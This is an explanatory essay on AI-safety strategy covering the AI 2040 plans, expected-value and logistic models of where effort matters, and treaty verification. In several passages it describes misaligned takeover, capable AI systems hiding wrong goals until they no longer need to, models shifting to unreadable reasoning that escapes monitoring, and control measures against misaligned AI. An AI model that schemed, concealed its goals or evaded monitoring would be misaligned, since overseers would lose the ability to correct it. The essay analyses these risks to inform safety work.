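# Playing to one's outs: in which AI futures can safety effort still change the result?

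## The question and where it came from

People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, do not have the time or money to prepare for every possible future. A researcher or funder can try to get governments and AI companies to coordinate, which in practice mostly means agreeing to slow down together. Or they can assume that no such agreement is coming and prepare for a race, in which companies build increasingly capable systems as fast as they can because their competitors are doing the same. One way to choose, called "playing to one's outs" after an expression from card games, is to find the futures in which a good result is still possible and work on those, even if they are not the most likely.

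The two kinds of work look quite different from day to day, as the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes in *Against SURA*. Someone working for a global pause tries to raise public awareness, educates politicians, and helps develop technology that countries could use to check whether others are keeping to a treaty. Someone preparing for a race wants the companies that take the danger seriously to be as far ahead as possible, to have good safety teams, and to be ready to use their lead for safety when the time comes.

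Plenty of research would be useful either way, but some choices help one effort at the other's expense. For example, an engineer who resigns in protest from a leading AI company may draw attention to the danger, but also leaves that company with one fewer person who worries about it.

### Alignment, takeover and political will

Alignment means getting an AI system's goals and behaviour to match what people intend. Developers train a model rather than writing out its goals, so they have to judge what it has learned largely from how it behaves. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes today's systems as slightly misaligned but still easy enough to get useful work out of. He thinks the problem may grow as systems approach superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Such systems would act more independently, be better at scheming coherently,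 and have options that never came up in training.

Most of this debate is about misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals people did not intend gain control that people cannot take back. Human extinction is one form it could take. A small group using perfectly obedient AI to seize power would be a different catastrophe, and solving alignment would not help prevent it.

Political will is how much delay and cost governments and AI companies will accept for the sake of safety. A government with a little political will might ask companies for safety reports, while one with a lot might halt training runs worth billions and let a rival's inspectors into its data centres. Political will can change quickly, and people can deliberately change it by campaigning, which doesn't make technical problems any easier. Alexander borrows the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change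 happens in crises and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. On that view, a plan can be worth writing even when no government would adopt it yet.

### Worlds and outs

A "world", in this debate, is one way the future might go, defined by facts such as how hard alignment is, whether the United States and China have a deal, how many months the leading company is ahead of the next one, and what year superintelligence arrives. Nobody knows which world they are in, so a careful person assigns some probability to many. Extra safety effort doesn't change the result in worlds where alignment is so easy that even careless companies get it right, or so hard that ten more years would not be enough. It can matter only in the worlds between these extremes, and people disagree about what those look like. Some picture a treaty, while others picture a nervous company with a six-month lead.

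The term "outs" in this question comes from Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. Ladish credits Eli Rose with pointing out that players of the card game Magic: The Gathering already had a name for the idea. An out is a card that would still let a losing player win, and thinking about outs changes the player's decisions.

Suppose a player is about to lose a card game to an opponent who has five points of life left. Of the thirty cards in the player's deck, one takes three points from the opponent and the other twenty-nine are no help. The player holds a single card, which can either restore some of the player's own life or take two points from the opponent. Healing cannot win the game, though it looks prudent and gives the player an extra turn. Even if the player draws the good card, the opponent still has two points left and then wins. Attacking leaves the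 player just one more draw, but it takes the opponent down to three points, so that draw has a one in thirty chance of winning the game.

So the right play raises the chance of winning from zero to about 3%, but it means losing sooner in the other 97% of cases. Because nothing else can win, the player arranges things so that the good card would be enough if it came, while still expecting that it won't.

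In AI, an out is a real path by which humanity could still avoid catastrophe. The card comparison makes the situation look a little better than it is, in two ways. First, a card player knows what is in the deck, while people working on AI safety have no list of their outs, and Ladish warns that they may have to spend most of their time looking for one. Second, the player in the example is certain to lose with any other line of play, so the gamble sacrifices nothing. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone is justified in being that sure about AI.

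### The plans, sorted by political will

The fullest list of possible paths comes from the AI Futures Project, a US research nonprofit. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a forecast in which a race between the US and China runs out of control. Its *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and published in July 2026, sets out what its six authors think should happen instead. In that scenario, the US and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. The project's launch post gives 2030 as the date without a deal.

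The authors set Plan A against several alternatives, which stand for the main ways the US could respond. Ryuta Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises how the project defines them:

- Plan A is an international slowdown that each side can verify, with nearly all AI research open to view.
- Plan B is sabotage of China's AI programme, by cyberattack or by physical force, to gain time that the US then spends on safety.
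- Plan C+ is a slowdown through domestic regulation, backed by measures such as export controls but without sabotage.
- Plan C leaves regulation out, and relies on the leading company to spend part of its lead over competitors on safety.
- Plan D is a race at close to full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety.
- Plan S is an indefinite halt to progress at the frontier, lasting a few years at the very least.

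On this view, political will mainly provides time. Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, estimated how long the most dangerous stretch would last under each plan, from when AI can automate the coding in AI research to when it would be capable of a takeover. Hamamoto reports his middle estimates as about six years under Plan A, two or three under Plan B depending on the kind of sabotage, a year and a half under C+, and roughly a year under both C and D. Lifland says he has little confidence in the exact figures. Still, they show why it matters which plan a safety researcher expects, since some projects that could be finished under Plan A would take too long under Plan D.

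A single concession can make the difference between Plan A and Plan C. In the scenario's Plan C, as Hamamoto recounts it, the president seeks an international deal, but the talks fail because China insists on checking compliance itself and the US refuses to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. The leading American company then briefly and reluctantly pauses until its competitors catch up.

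Plans A to D are roughly in order of political will, from most to least. Plan B fits this order badly because it takes a very determined government, but one that aims to beat a rival, and it carries a high risk of war. Plan S would need at least as much will as Plan A. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the people behind the project have some sympathy for Plan S but hold back because they think a full halt would be hard to win support for and unlikely to last.

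Writers also use the plan letters differently. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), who later co-authored *AI 2040*, sorted plans from A to E by political will. Plan A allowed ten years for safety work, Plan B allowed one to three years, and Plan C gave a leading company two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company did what it could with a limited share of the computing power. In Plan E, almost nobody was trying, so the main job was to create political will. Alexander uses only two categories, a "Plan A" that covers any lasting global pause, including Plan S, and a "Plan C" that covers every world in which the race continues.

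*AI 2040* recommends Plan A but judges Plan D the most likely of the set. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, defended making such a recommendation even to an audience that will probably not listen. "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", he said in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes. His reasoning is close to the card player's and is open to the same doubts.

### From 2022 to the present dispute

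The argument about outs is older than the lettered plans. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted an essay on the forum LessWrong arguing that humanity was very probably doomed and should try to "die with dignity". The essay appeared on April Fools' Day, but Ladish, who had heard Yudkowsky make the same points at other times, took it as mostly serious. In his reply, Ladish kept the strategy but renamed it "playing to your outs".

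Few people in the field were then counting on governments. Alexander recalls that until about 2023 most thought a global pause was unlikely and favoured preparing for a race. After ChatGPT made the public aware of AI, a pause began to look more attainable, and people shifted effort towards it. Holden Karnofsky, in *Success without dignity*, argued against Yudkowsky that there was a real chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the field working on the problem hardly grew.

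By autumn 2026 the disagreement had become an open argument about what people at AI companies should do. Alexander published *Against SURA* on 31 October. SURA is his label for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that a company or employee who sees the danger must stop, whatever others do. He thinks this would give up the chance of a well-run Plan C and do little or nothing to bring about a global pause.

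The replies came quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answered that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, said Alexander had picked a weak target. A company could pause conditionally, move its staff to alignment and products in the meantime, and resume training if nobody followed. If that is workable, it removes much of the conflict between the two efforts, since a company that tries for a pause and fails still has its safety team. Irving concedes that companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do, which they are not used to doing. At the end of November, Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objected to Plan C itself. He wrote that, however careful its tone,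 it amounts in practice to the openly nationalist case for racing, that we are the good guys and so should get there first.

Alexander's first choice is still a pause that includes governments. His second, in a reply quoted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. So Mowshowitz has a point when he says that the practical differences are smaller than they look. Nearly everyone in the exchange would take a global pause if they could get one. They disagree about how much to give up for a better chance of it, and how much to keep in reserve in case it never comes.

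### Three answers

One answer is to work for coordination. Its supporters hold that the worlds with a verified slowdown or a halt are the ones where survival has decent odds, so even a modest increase in the chance of reaching them is very valuable. This work includes both persuasion and preparation. A government that suddenly wanted a treaty would need a way to verify it, and Alexander thinks the monitoring technology is still a year or two from ready.

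Another answer is to focus on the reckless worlds, where Plan C or Plan D happens. The argument is that these worlds are likely, that few people in them will be working on safety, and that a small team with a few months and some computing power might decide the outcome. This answer also rests on a hope, that alignment is easy enough for a rushed team to manage.

The remaining answer is to bet on neither. A person who takes it plans for the mainline, the course of events they think most likely, tries to improve the outcome there, and stays ready for good luck without assuming in advance what form it will take. Yudkowsky is its best-known advocate. In practice it can overlap with preparing for a race, since many people's mainline is a race, but they plan for the race they expect, including the parts that make it look unwinnable. Someone who focuses on reckless worlds because effort could change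 the result there has instead chosen a future partly for being winnable, and will be inclined to assume whatever makes it so.

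## How to calculate where effort does the most good

Choosing among these answers requires comparing futures that differ in how likely they are and how much anyone can do about them. The usual tool is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the worth of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products.

Take a single world to begin with. Suppose it has a 30% chance of coming about, and a research project would raise the chance of survival in it from 50% to 52%. The project then adds 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 percentage points to humanity's overall chance of survival. Surviving may also be worth more in some worlds than in others, since people could avoid an AI takeover and still end up under a permanent dictatorship. So the calculation needs one more factor, the value of the future if people survive. Doing the same for every world and adding the results gives the whole formula:

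value of effort = sum over all worlds of (probability of the world × rise in the chance of survival there × value of the future if people survive)

A world's savable probability is the probability of that world times the amount by which safety effort raises the chance of survival there. Leverage is that same increase times the value of the future. It measures how much good the effort does if that world comes about, however likely that is.

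A project can easily do more good in an unlikely world than in the most likely one. If a project raises the chance of survival by only 0.1 percentage points in a world with a 60% probability, it adds 0.06 points overall. If the same project adds 2 points in a world with a 10% probability, it adds 0.2 points overall, more than three times as much. Effort can also do little good in the world with the greatest expected loss. A world with a 50% probability and only a 2% chance of survival accounts for 49 points of expected loss, but if no available work can change that 2%, none of the loss can be prevented.

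*Different senses of alignment by default* uses nearly the same formula and calls the worlds where human choices change the result most "affectable worlds". It sorts opinions about alignment into five levels, from the view that it is guaranteed to the view that it is nearly impossible. Its author gives slightly less than even odds to the level where alignment needs special effort and that effort works, but still thinks this level may dominate the sum.

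People often leave the value of the future out of this calculation. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) includes separate estimates by two of the nonprofit's researchers of how good the future would be, without an AI takeover, if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027 or by the end of 2035. On a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future, one researcher gave 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other gave 0.044 and 0.068. The first researcher's estimates are roughly four to five times the second's, but the choice between worlds depends only on the ratio between the two dates. Those ratios are fairly close, with 2035 being 29% better by the first researcher's estimates and 54% better by the second's. Work aimed at 2027 would have to reduce takeover risk by that much more to be equally worthwhile. The researchers add that they might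 have ranked the two dates in the opposite order on another day. The examples below treat survival as equally valuable in every world.

### The logistic curve

The hardest factor to estimate is how far effort raises the chance of survival. A common shortcut is to assume that a given amount of effort multiplies the odds of survival by the same number in every world. Odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio, so multiplying the odds by a fixed number adds a fixed amount to the log odds. The chance of survival plotted against log odds is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends.

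The curve entered this debate in 2017 with *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An investor asks a security expert to advise a drone startup whose head does not take security seriously, and argues that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. The expert replies that the odds against this project are about a million to one, and that good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, which leaves a chance that still rounds to 0%. For a project with a 15% chance, the same fivefold improvement in odds would raise the chance to about 47%.

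The slope of the curve shows how much a small push is worth at each point. Write p for the chance of survival and x for the log odds. Then

x = ln(p / (1 − p)), which rearranges to p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Differentiating p with respect to x gives

dp/dx = e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x))².

The slope is the product of 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which is p, and e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x)), which is 1 − p, so it equals p(1 − p). It is 0.25 when survival has a 50% chance, 0.16 at 20% or 80%, and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. The same small push therefore raises the chance of survival about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%.

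Because the curve is symmetrical, a nearly safe world is as hard to improve as a nearly doomed one. A pessimist should therefore look for worlds that are better than expected, which is what playing to one's outs means. An optimist should look for worlds that are worse than expected, which is ordinary contingency planning.

### An example with three worlds

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that there are only three possible worlds. The won world has a 20% chance of being ours, and survival there is 97% likely. The contested world has a 30% chance, with survival 50% likely, and the lost world has a 50% chance, with survival 2% likely. Overall, survival is about 35% likely. Now suppose some work adds 0.1 to the log odds of survival in every world, which multiplies the odds by about 1.1.

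| World | Chance of the world | Survival before | Survival after | Points added to overall survival | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 20% | 97% | 97.3% | 0.06 | 6% |
| Contested | 30% | 50% | 52.5% | 0.75 | 83% |
| Lost | 50% | 2% | 2.2% | 0.10 | 11% |

About 83% of the gain comes from the contested world. The lost world is the most likely of the three and accounts for about three quarters of the expected loss but only 11% of the gain.

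That result depends mostly on two assumptions, both open to dispute. One is that effort shifts the log odds equally everywhere. For the lost world to matter as much as the contested one, a unit of effort would have to shift the log odds nearly eight times as far in the lost world. That difference is big but not absurd if, for example, hardly anyone works on safety in the lost world and thousands do in the contested one.

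The other assumption is that the push is small. A breakthrough that multiplied the odds of survival by twenty would raise the chance of survival from 50% to 95% in the contested world and from 2% to 29% in the lost world. The gain is smaller in the lost world, but that world is more likely, so the breakthrough would add about as much to the overall chance of survival through one as through the other. Someone who thinks they have a real chance at a result that large has less reason to avoid working on bleak worlds than someone making small improvements.

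The example also shows why an overall estimate of survival is not enough. Putting the overall figure of 35.4% straight into the slope formula gives 0.354 × 0.646, or about 0.23, but the correct average slope across the three worlds is about 0.09. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) explains the gap with a bill before a city council. In one version, the councillors are undecided and the bill has even odds. In the other, the mayor has already decided and the councillors will follow, so the odds are even only because the campaigner doesn't know the mayor's decision. Lobbying the councillors is worth much more if they are undecided.

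The average slope equals exactly m(1 − m) minus the variance of p, where p is the chance of success in each world and m is its average. The variance, which measures how widely the chances differ between worlds, is about 0.14 here, and subtracting it removes 60% of the apparent value of effort. Forethought found a reduction of about the same size for a different question, whether a civilisation that survives will flourish, and thought it surprisingly small. Even if most worlds are already decided, a good part of the value of effort remains.

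### Improving a world, or making a better one likelier

The calculation so far treats the probability of each world as fixed. That works for a researcher who takes politics as given, but not for someone campaigning for a treaty, who is trying to change those probabilities.

Suppose a campaign moves one percentage point of probability from the lost world to the contested world, so the chance of the first falls from 50% to 49% and the chance of the second rises from 30% to 31%. The chance of survival is 2% in the lost world and 50% in the contested world, so overall survival rises by 0.01 × 48, or 0.48 points. To do as much good within the contested world, researchers would have to raise its survival chance by 1.6 points, since 0.3 × 1.6 is also 0.48.

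For the campaigner, the value of moving probability from one world to another depends on how much their chances of survival differ, not on the slope of the curve. Moving one point of probability from the contested world to the won world adds 0.47 points to the overall chance of survival. That is almost as much as moving one from lost to contested, even though small improvements within the won world add almost nothing.

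The exchange rate of 1.6 to 1 depends on how likely the contested world already is. Researchers would need to add 4.8 points to match the campaign if that world's chance were 10%, but only 0.8 points if it were 60%. Each kind of work also makes the other more valuable. If campaigners raised the contested world's chance from 30% to 40%, every point researchers had added to the chance of survival there would count for a third more.

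The calculation depends heavily on what separates the worlds. Campaigning can make the lost world less likely if it is lost because governments will not slow down, but even a ten-year treaty doesn't help if it is lost because alignment would take fifty years of work. An analyst can also count a treaty's benefit twice. A treaty raises the chance of survival within each world if the worlds differ only in how hard alignment is, and makes a better world more likely if they differ in whether a treaty exists. Either description gives the right total as long as the analyst counts the treaty's benefit only once.

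### A threshold of unknown difficulty

Nobody has measured the logistic curve for AI safety. People use it because it is simple and has roughly the right shape. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) starts from a different model, meant for one-off problems such as proving a theorem. Each problem has a difficulty, D, the amount of effort needed to solve it. Any less effort achieves nothing, and nobody knows D beforehand.

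If people have put in effort z, the chance that they have done enough is the probability that the difficulty D is at most z. A little more effort changes the result only if D is just above z. So the value per unit of extra effort is the probability density of D at z, which is the chance that D lies in a small range just above z, divided by the width of that range.

To use this, one needs a guess about how the probability is spread. For problems where people can't name even the order of magnitude, Cotton-Barratt suggests spreading it evenly on a logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. That gives

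chance of success after effort z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

chance of success from one more unit of effort = 1 / (z × ln(y/x)).

Each doubling of effort then adds the same amount to the chance of success. If alignment might take anything from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, that amount is about 10 percentage points.

This model can give very different results from the logistic curve. Suppose the range is still 10 to 10,000 researcher-years. In a reckless world, people complete only 11.5 researcher-years before superintelligence arrives, which gives them a 2% chance. In a better organised world they complete 316, which gives them a 50% chance. Under the threshold model, doubling the effort adds ten points in both worlds, raising the chance to 12% in the reckless one and 60% in the organised one. Under the logistic model, a doubling that raises the organised world's chance from 50% to 60% raises the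 reckless world's only from 2% to 3%.

The contrast is even greater for one person. Under the threshold model, a single extra researcher-year adds about 1.2 points in the reckless world and less than 0.05 in the organised one, a difference of more than twenty-five times. A 2% chance of survival can mean that a world is beyond help or only that hardly anyone has tried, and the two models differ on which it means.

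Conversely, the threshold model can give an extra researcher-year no value even when survival has a 50% chance, where the logistic curve is steepest. Suppose people have put in 100 researcher-years, and alignment is equally likely to need 10 or 10,000. One more researcher-year would change nothing. As in the mayor example, the 50% reflects people's uncertainty about a result that is already settled.

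The logistic curve is a special case of the threshold model. If effort is measured on the log-odds scale and difficulty follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution, then the density of difficulty is p(1 − p). So the disagreement is about the shape of people's uncertainty over how hard alignment is. Someone with a best guess and moderate doubt on either side should use something like the logistic curve, while someone who finds ten researcher-years and ten thousand about equally plausible should use the flatter distribution.

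Cotton-Barratt intended the flat version for problems where no tenfold range of difficulty has more than about a 30% chance of containing the true difficulty. Alignment seems a fair candidate, since informed people's estimates of its difficulty run from automatic to impossible. But the approximation fails near the edges. If a solution must include a large block of routine work, nobody can succeed before finishing that block. If some slow but reliable method exists, the chance of success jumps when effort reaches the amount that method requires. Where a solution may not exist, we have to multiply the value of trying by the chance that one does.

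Failed attempts are also informative. In the example above, 316 researcher-years without success would rule out the lower half of the range and double the chance that the next year of work succeeds. This holds only if all effort is alike. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) models someone with a fixed budget who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and can't tell whether a failure means a bad approach or a hard problem. The best strategy is then to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to old ones, so a field's total hours are a weaker guide to its progress than the threshold model assumes.

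### Why a community should split up

If every hour of work raised the chance of survival by the same amount, then under the formula everyone should work on the same world. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) make the same point about budgets in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*. When benefits add up and returns don't diminish, the best plan is to spend everything on whatever gives the most benefit per dollar.

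In practice, returns do diminish, and Cotton-Barratt explains in *Areas of endeavour* why they often do so in a regular way. A research field may have many separate problems, whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude and have little to do with how useful the solutions are. If roughly equal numbers of problems take a month, a year and a decade, then solving each group takes about ten times as much effort as the one before and brings a similar benefit. Each doubling of the field's total effort therefore produces about the same amount of progress. The pattern roughly holds whether people start with the easiest problems, start with those that offer the most benefit for the effort, or work on all of them at once. It breaks down near the beginning and end of a field, and where one discovery matters far more than the rest.

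With returns like these, effort does the most good when it is divided in proportion to each world's share of the savable probability. Suppose a hundred people each specialise in one of the three worlds from the earlier example, and each doubling of the people on a world adds the same amount to its log odds. The gain from one more person is then proportional to the world's share of the savable probability divided by the number of people already there. The total gain is greatest when one more person would add the same amount in every world, which puts about 83 people on the contested world, 11 on the lost one and 6 on the won one.

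By contrast, a single person should usually work only where the next worker would add the most, because one career is too small a part of the total for returns to diminish much within it. Splitting a career between two worlds would mean learning two fields for little benefit. The best choice depends on where everyone else already works. If 95 people were working on the contested world, 4 on the lost world and 1 on the won world, the next person would do about three times as much good in the lost world as in the contested one, and about seven times as much in the won world.

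That calculation causes trouble when many people make it at once. If all hundred noticed the shortage and moved, nobody would be left working on the contested world. *The value of coordination*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that asking only what difference one person makes works badly in a community of thousands who react to each other's choices. It is better to ask how the whole group should divide up and who is best suited to each part.

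Diminishing returns also make it easy to overestimate what a newcomer adds. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected to dividing a 10% chance that the alignment field averts disaster by the number of people in it. That gives the average contribution, but 500 people probably have far more than half the chance that 1,000 would have. If 500 people had an 8% chance and 1,000 had a 10% chance, each of the second 500 would add less than half the average.

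### What these models leave out

The formula adds across worlds because only one of them will happen. Within a single world, people may have to survive several dangers, so the chances of surviving each one are multiplied. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes, one with a 4% chance of survival and the other with 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because 9% of 40% is 3.6%, while 4% of 80% is only 3.2%. An analyst who dismissed the first catastrophe as hopeless would therefore choose the worse option.

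People seem to make this mistake naturally. Across the experiments, 2,072 participants divided imaginary budgets between disasters. On average, they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the dangers they were least likely to survive.

A related rule of thumb from Forethought, for someone working on only one of several dangers, is to plan as if the others will turn out well. Preventing an AI takeover is worth most in worlds where people also avoid a nuclear war, so those are the worlds to have in mind when choosing how to prevent it. The rule calls for optimism only about the other dangers, not about how easy one's own problem is.

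The three-world example also assumes that each piece of work helps in only one world or helps equally in all of them. Real projects can help in several worlds by different amounts. For example, a better way to detect deception in AI systems might help both a rushed company and a treaty inspector, but not equally. Some work is valuable mainly because it shows which world people are in, and a calculation that fixes the probabilities at the start leaves out that value. The models also leave out uncertainty about whether the models themselves are right, and any reasons people have for caring about log odds for their own sake.

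The most serious omission is effort that does harm. The formula allows for negative changes in survival, but people tend to enter only positive ones. Suppose a group of safety researchers joins a leading AI company and raises survival in the contested world by one point, which raises overall survival by 0.3 points. If their work also speeds up the race enough to move one percentage point of probability from the contested world to the lost one, that lowers overall survival by 0.48 points, which is more than they gained. Researchers who leave to campaign for a pause can also do harm. They raise overall survival by 0.48 points for every point of probability they move out of the lost world, but lower it by 0.3 for every point that survival in the contested world falls because the safety team is weaker.

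An action can also help in one world and hurt in another. *Different senses of alignment by default* raises the concern that policies designed for a world where alignment is almost impossible could be counterproductive if the problem is hard but solvable.

People often disagree even about whether an effect is positive. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Karnofsky recommends four kinds of work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and AI projects that are both successful and careful. But Karnofsky notes that many of the intended readers assume such projects do more harm than good. Two people could agree on the probability of every world and the shape of every curve, and still give opposite advice to someone with a job offer from one of these projects.

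## The case for working towards well-coordinated worlds

Anyone who believes that nearly every race ends badly will find that job offer easier to decide on. If nobody can make the race safe, helping a careful company win achieves little, and the most useful work is whatever makes a race less likely.

Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, make this case about as strongly as anyone in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They think human extinction is the default result if companies build superintelligence soon. They think solving alignment may take decades, and researchers cannot yet properly inspect an AI system's motives, even in principle.

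Kokotajlo is less pessimistic but reaches a similar conclusion. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote up, he argues that a few months is far too little time to make superintelligence safe. A capable system with the wrong goals may realise this and hide it until it no longer needs to, so developers cannot simply test for the problem and fix it. They may have to stop several times and restart training with a different design. The safety measures themselves can also take time. He expects the whole job to take more than a year.

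The strength of the argument depends on how likely people are to survive a race. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a verified slowdown has a 10% chance of happening and that people survive 85% of slowdowns. If they survive only 2% of races, a campaign that raises the chance of a slowdown by one percentage point adds 0.83 points to overall survival. To do as much good, researchers preparing for a race would have to raise survival in races from 2% to 2.9%, improving the odds by nearly half. But if people survive 30% of races, the campaign adds only 0.55 points, and the researchers can match it by improving the odds by 3%. So the case for coordination is very strong for someone who expects a race to end badly, and much weaker for someone who thinks people have a fair chance of surviving one.

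Supporters of coordination see reason to work on it before governments are ready to agree. Barnett and Scher write that there is not enough political will for a halt, and conclude that people should build the means to carry one out in the meantime. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, describes workable ways to check compliance with AI agreements and argues that investing in them now affects what is politically possible later.

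This work is cheap compared with the data centres it would regulate. The interview summary puts the initial monitoring hardware at a few billion dollars, or perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. The field is also tiny, so one more good engineer could make a noticeable difference. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a planning workshop of about 40 people, and the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has proposed a consortium of government and industry to develop the tools.

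### How Plan A would work

Plan A relies on advanced AI needing huge numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than software. As Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A*, only a few companies can design these chips and only a few factories can make them, all within reach of the American or Chinese government. The two governments would tell these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. They would also trace the chips already in use, most of which sit in enormous data centres. Plan A estimates that they could find 98.5% of the chips in use. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors could visit.

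Neither government has to trust the other. The AI Futures Project assumes that China would hide as many chips as it could, and calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and still have substantial uncertainty.

In the scenario, the monitoring equipment isn't ready when the deal is signed, so the two countries start with a cruder measure, a ban of about six months in 2029 on AI research that uses a lot of computing power. Such a ban is fairly easy to check, according to *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the scenario's supplements. Each side declares its computers and lets inspectors visit, without giving them access to the software. Training resumes in January 2030, when both countries are confident that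 they can stop anyone from stealing the models. Otherwise, they would stay paused.

From then on, the plan divides data centres into two kinds. Inference centres run finished models for customers, and their chips are connected too slowly to train new models efficiently. Customers' conversations stay about as private as they are now. In research centres, where companies train models and run experiments, almost everything becomes public, including the code and the AI systems' written reasoning. The main exceptions are some training data and the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief copy it.

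To protect the weights, the plan limits what can leave a research centre to about one megabyte per second, except for finished models sent to an inference centre. At that rate, a petabyte would take more than thirty years to get out, but a terabyte less than twelve days, so the protection depends on how big the models are by then.

Open research is the most unusual part of the plan, and *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as the main way the two countries would work out what the rules should be. At present, a regulator who wants advice on the newest systems has to ask AI company employees, because hardly anyone else has the information. If research were public, any expert could look for mistakes in a safety case, which is a company's argument that a system is safe enough to build. Many more people could also do alignment research on the latest models.

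Openness would also weaken one reason for racing. Many researchers like that today's models reason in readable text, because people can monitor it. But each company has a motive to develop models that reason in an unreadable internal code, in case a competitor does so first. A company would gain much less from this if every competitor could copy the result at once.

But secret projects could copy it too. The supplement estimates, very roughly, that 67% of progress in AI algorithms would leak under full openness. The figure is 47% if companies work behind a security barrier and release edited reports, and 14% if the researchers can't leave the site or send anything out. The supplement accepts the 67% figure because it treats bad government regulation as a greater concern than secret projects.

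With these checks in place, the US and China raise a shared limit on AI capabilities until the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the best human experts. They then keep the limit there for several years and use those systems to study alignment. Alexander hopes that systems at this level will be similar enough to today's that current alignment techniques still partly work. If the techniques fail, the plan relies on control, which means preventing misaligned AI systems from doing serious harm. The systems stay in guarded data centres while AI from other companies and countries monitors them, and people investigate anything suspicious. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, and says that is why nobody in the scenario builds one yet.

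Kokotajlo doubts that a decade of human research alone would be enough, but thinks a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might solve alignment in a few years. In one year, they would do 100 billion researcher-years of thinking, compared with the 10,000 at the top of the range in the earlier threshold example. If AI work counts as much as human work, Plan A could succeed even if alignment is extremely hard. But this depends on the AI systems doing the research honestly, and on people being able to tell whether they are.

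The plan also creates a new danger, because countries keep building data centres during the slowdown. If the deal collapsed, the race would restart with far more computing power. Kokotajlo guesses, in Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it ten times as fast. The plan therefore calls for each new data centre to have a kill switch that either government could use. Alternatively, the US could build its new centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them if war came, so the owners would have good reason to destroy the chips first. Kokotajlo says Plan A could do without this safeguard but would be riskier.

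### Slowing down or stopping

Supporters of Plan S, the indefinite halt, disagree about when development should restart. The AI Futures Project lists possible conditions, including enough progress on alignment, reliable lie detectors, and people with enhanced intelligence to do the research.

The project prefers Plan A mainly because it doubts that any deal would last. Alexander points out that the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Technical progress also limits how long anyone could wait. As chips and algorithms improve, people may eventually be able to train a dangerous system on equipment a university could afford, and inspectors could not find every machine of that size.

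Lifland, a co-author, puts the chance of such a deal collapsing or losing much of its force within five years at roughly 35% to 40%. If it collapsed after three years, Plan A would have provided three years of help from improving AI, while Plan S would have gained time but much less research. The estimate is also a problem for Plan A, which needs the deal to last ten years. If the risk were the same in the second five years, the deal would have only about a 40% chance of staying intact that long, so the kill switches are quite likely to matter.

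Supporters of Plan S think this help from AI is less useful than it looks. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Nate Soares of MIRI predicts that people working on alignment with AI systems would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably not to build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, which people who had come that far would be unlikely to accept. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

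A halt would also be easier for governments to manage. Under Plan S, regulators mostly have to keep refusing permission to train, whereas under Plan A they must keep deciding for years which systems are safe to train, while companies with a lot of money at stake press them to continue. Some supporters would also dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, so that nobody could race quickly if the deal failed. But a country with a hidden stock of chips would then have a much bigger advantage, because nobody else could catch up.

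The main disagreement is whether AI at the level of a human expert would speed up alignment research enough to justify the risk of building it. People don't have to settle this before choosing what to work on, because Plan A starts with a halt, and both plans need a treaty, a record of where the chips are, and inspectors both sides accept.

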